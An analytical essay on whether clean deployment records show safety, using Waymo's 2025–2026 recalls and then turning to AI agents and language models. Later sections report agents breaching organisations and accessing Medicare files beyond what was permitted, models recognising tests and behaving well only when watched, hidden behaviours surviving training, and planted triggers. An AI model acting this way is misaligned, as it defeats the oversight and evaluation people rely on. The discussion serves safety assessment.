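American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. It traces them to software that prioritized moving out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for the bus.

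*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, which corrected the fault. Every mile before 20 August was driven on software outside the recall, so those miles gave no evidence about the fault. Similarly, the 23 leap seconds before 2007 gave no evidence about a Linux fault that developers introduced that year.

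The update did not end the violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 by mid-January, the latest on 12 January. According to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026), the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. The update may have missed part of the fault, or a second fault may have had the same effect. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is some evidence of improvement, but American schools close for much of the summer, so the cars had less than eight months of driving around school buses.

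Another rare condition caused a failure on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car slowed down for a flooded section of a 40-mile-an-hour road but drove in anyway. Waymo restricted its cars in bad weather the same day and then recalled all 3,791. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the regulator estimated that 100% had the defect. One would expect this when every car runs the same software.

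Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June after at least 13 cases, seven in San Francisco and six in Phoenix, in which its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some of the cars had passed signs saying the ramp was closed. Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways in May while it worked on a fix.

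By October the cars were using freeways again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. On 10 November a Waymo car used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then banned the company's cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles on 19 November, with no remedy ready. It filed a second recall that day, after a car following a police officer's directions briefly lost sight of the officer and then had a collision. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times,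 2026).

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so a comparison of crash rates could not have revealed them. On 24 September, between the two freeway recalls, Waymo called its crash data "unequivocal". The data may well be unequivocal about crashes, but a car that enters a closed lane at night when no one is working there does not affect the crash rate, even though it could kill a road worker by doing the same thing an hour later.

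The remedies also change what later mileage can show. Waymo dealt with floods by keeping its cars away from them, and with closed lanes by staying off freeways. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* notes that the fleet went back to mostly local roads and minor highways. This is sensible, since a car that isn't on the freeway cannot enter a closed lane there. But the clean miles that follow don't test whether the cars can handle these conditions, just as switching a machine off on New Year's Eve in 1999 didn't test whether it could handle the date change.

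### How developers appeal to the record

In its more careful claims about its record, Waymo writes that its crash comparison is not meant to establish that its cars are safe enough. It makes that judgement in a safety case, which it completes before releasing a version of the software, and then uses the crash data to check the method. This is close to what Strigini and his colleagues recommend, because the belief that the cars are safe enough rests on several kinds of evidence and the mileage only has to support it.

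An operating record is sometimes used to predict performance in new conditions. Waymo writes that repeating the cycle of release and checking gives it more reason to expect comparable crash reductions in places where it has not yet operated. It is planning services in Singapore, London and Munich, and adapting its software to a new model of car. Its record in five American cities is fair evidence that the process transfers between American cities, but weaker evidence that it will transfer to London, where traffic drives on the left.

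Waymo made the clearest appeal to its operating record in January 2026, when the California regulator asked whether a company should make a fresh 30-day attestation before a significant change in where its cars operate, such as a move onto freeways. The regulator had introduced the requirement so that a fleet would gain experience on the road before it carried passengers. Waymo answered that it made sense for newcomers but not for operators that had "already established the 'on-road experience' of their vehicles". Ten months later the state banned its cars from freeways. The experience Waymo cited was mostly on other roads, though a new attestation might not have prevented the ban, since 30 days of driving could easily include no closed lane.

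Developers of language models publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model, and risk reports, which argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. To support that argument, a developer can point to months of use of the same model without a serious incident, or argue that a new model closely resembles an older one that people have used safely. The first is an ordinary operating record, but the second also needs evidence that the resemblance holds for the behaviour in question. A few weeks of further training can be enough to break that resemblance, as the school-bus release did for Waymo's cars.

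### Incidents that the record did not contain

Every calculation from a clean record assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. This is reasonable for a crash that injures someone, but much less so for the work of AI agents. These are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, often so quickly and in such volume that nobody reviews all of their work.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. The tests should not have touched real organisations. Because the breaches did not happen while customers were using a product, a deployment record might have left them out even if somebody had noticed them at once. The models' public record in early July did not include them.

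In the second case, an agent obtained access to files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August, at least six weeks later. An incident report drawn up in July would have omitted it, even if the company had reported everything it knew.

These two cases do not tell us how many incidents remain undiscovered, but they do show how to discount a clean record. If people notice only a share d of failures, then n uses with no known failure support a limit of

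3 ÷ (n × d)

instead of 3 ÷ n. Ten million tasks with no known incident would suggest a rate below one in 3.3 million if people noticed every failure. If they noticed one in a hundred, the limit would be one in 33,000. Nobody knows d for today's agents, and it probably differs a great deal between kinds of failure. A deleted database gets attention quickly, whereas an agent that reads files it should not have opened may leave everything working.

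If incidents typically take two months to come to light, the latest two months of any record do not yet provide much evidence. The newest model has been running during those same months.

Even with driverless cars, outsiders had to notice some of the failures. The federal inquiry into how the cars behaved around school buses began in October 2025 after press reports. School districts kept their own counts, and the totals depend on who counted and what they included. The recall report lists 12 citations, while Austin documented 19 violations and Atlanta six, over periods that don't quite match.

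The number of uses can be just as uncertain. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided reported incidents with driverless cars by 23.4 million miles of driving in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. Ordinary American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The paper cautions against reading much into this comparison because the incidents include near misses and software anomalies and come from several states, while the miles come only from California. Language models have no unit as obvious as miles, so somebody first has to decide whether to count conversations, tasks or single actions, and then the developer has to publish the count.

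### How an AI system differs from a date counter

Unlike the 2038 fault, which stays the same from year to year, Waymo's software and large language models change often. The fault that caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses was about eleven weeks old when the company began replacing the faulty software. Frequent new versions weaken a long record, since most of it may describe software that no longer runs, but they also shorten the life of a fault. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood, whereas Telstra left a known date fault in place for years. A record covering many short-lived versions is therefore better evidence about how well a company finds and repairs mistakes than about any one version. Repairs to language models are harder to trust, because experiments by Dubiński and colleagues showed that extra training can hide a behaviour from ordinary tests without removing it.

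The range of tasks given to AI systems also grows. A fuel station gauge will do the same job in 2038 as it does today, but Waymo has added freeways, and language models have gone from answering questions to running programs and handling files. A clean record on the old tasks is therefore weaker evidence about the new ones. A model that has held a billion harmless conversations has had few chances to misuse a password. After safety training, the models that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied behaved well in chat-style tests, so a record of their chats would have looked clean, but much of their bad behaviour could remain when they carried out tasks.

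A date counter behaves the same in a test as in real use, so setting the clock to 2038 makes it roll over. A capable language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes passing weaker evidence that it is free of faults. For the engineer who had a 10% suspicion of a fault, a clean result on a test that catches 90% of such faults reduced the suspicion to 1.1%. If the model recognised the test half the time and behaved well whenever it did, the test would catch only 45% of such faults, and the same clean result would leave a suspicion of 5.8%.

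This last difference makes evidence from deployment more valuable, because every other setting only imitates real use. That evidence is less useful if a model can also recognise when people are watching. Months of closely monitored work would then be good evidence only of how the model behaves when monitored, and the developer would need some other reason to trust it without supervision.

### The case for trusting deployment records

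The strongest point in favour of AI records is that they cover varied conditions. A million copies of a gauge with a date fault are all in the same state until 2038, so the clean record of one copy adds nothing to that of another. A million conversations with a language model mostly differ in topic and wording. The model also chooses its words partly at random, so even repeating the same question is a new trial. Angell and colleagues found that repeating a question thousands of times can bring out a harmful answer that one try would miss. Users repeat questions on that scale in ordinary use.

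Suppose a phrase that triggers harmful behaviour occurs in one conversation in a million, and people have ten million conversations a day with the model. The phrase then comes up about ten times a day. If the model fails every time and people notice only one failure in a hundred, they should still notice about three a month. If the fault were there, a month with no noticed failures would have only a 5% chance. No laboratory could guess the phrase with so little effort. A large and varied record is strong evidence about conditions that already occur in ordinary use, provided that somebody is looking for failures.

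Experiments with planted triggers may make the problem look worse than it is in practice, because researchers choose triggers that ordinary use will miss. Conditions that arise by accident from the training data are not chosen this way, and some of those found so far, such as requests for answers in a format that resembles code, are common. This argument does not apply to conditions that nobody has met yet, including future dates, or to tasks that people have not yet given to AI systems.

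If an AI company keeps transcripts of what its models did, it can search them again whenever it learns of a new kind of failure. It can then find earlier cases that went unnoticed and estimate how often the failure occurred. A company that deletes transcripts to protect privacy may be making the right choice, but its record will include only the failures people noticed at the time.

A record that includes failures can also be useful. Waymo's cars usually failed in ways that hurt no one. During the power cut they stopped instead of driving through dark intersections, which is some evidence that their designers had chosen the safer way to fail, although a stopped car can also block an ambulance. Small failures also gave warning of larger ones. By 9 November 2026, cars had entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times without a reported injury, which gave California reason to take them off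 freeways before one hit a road crew.
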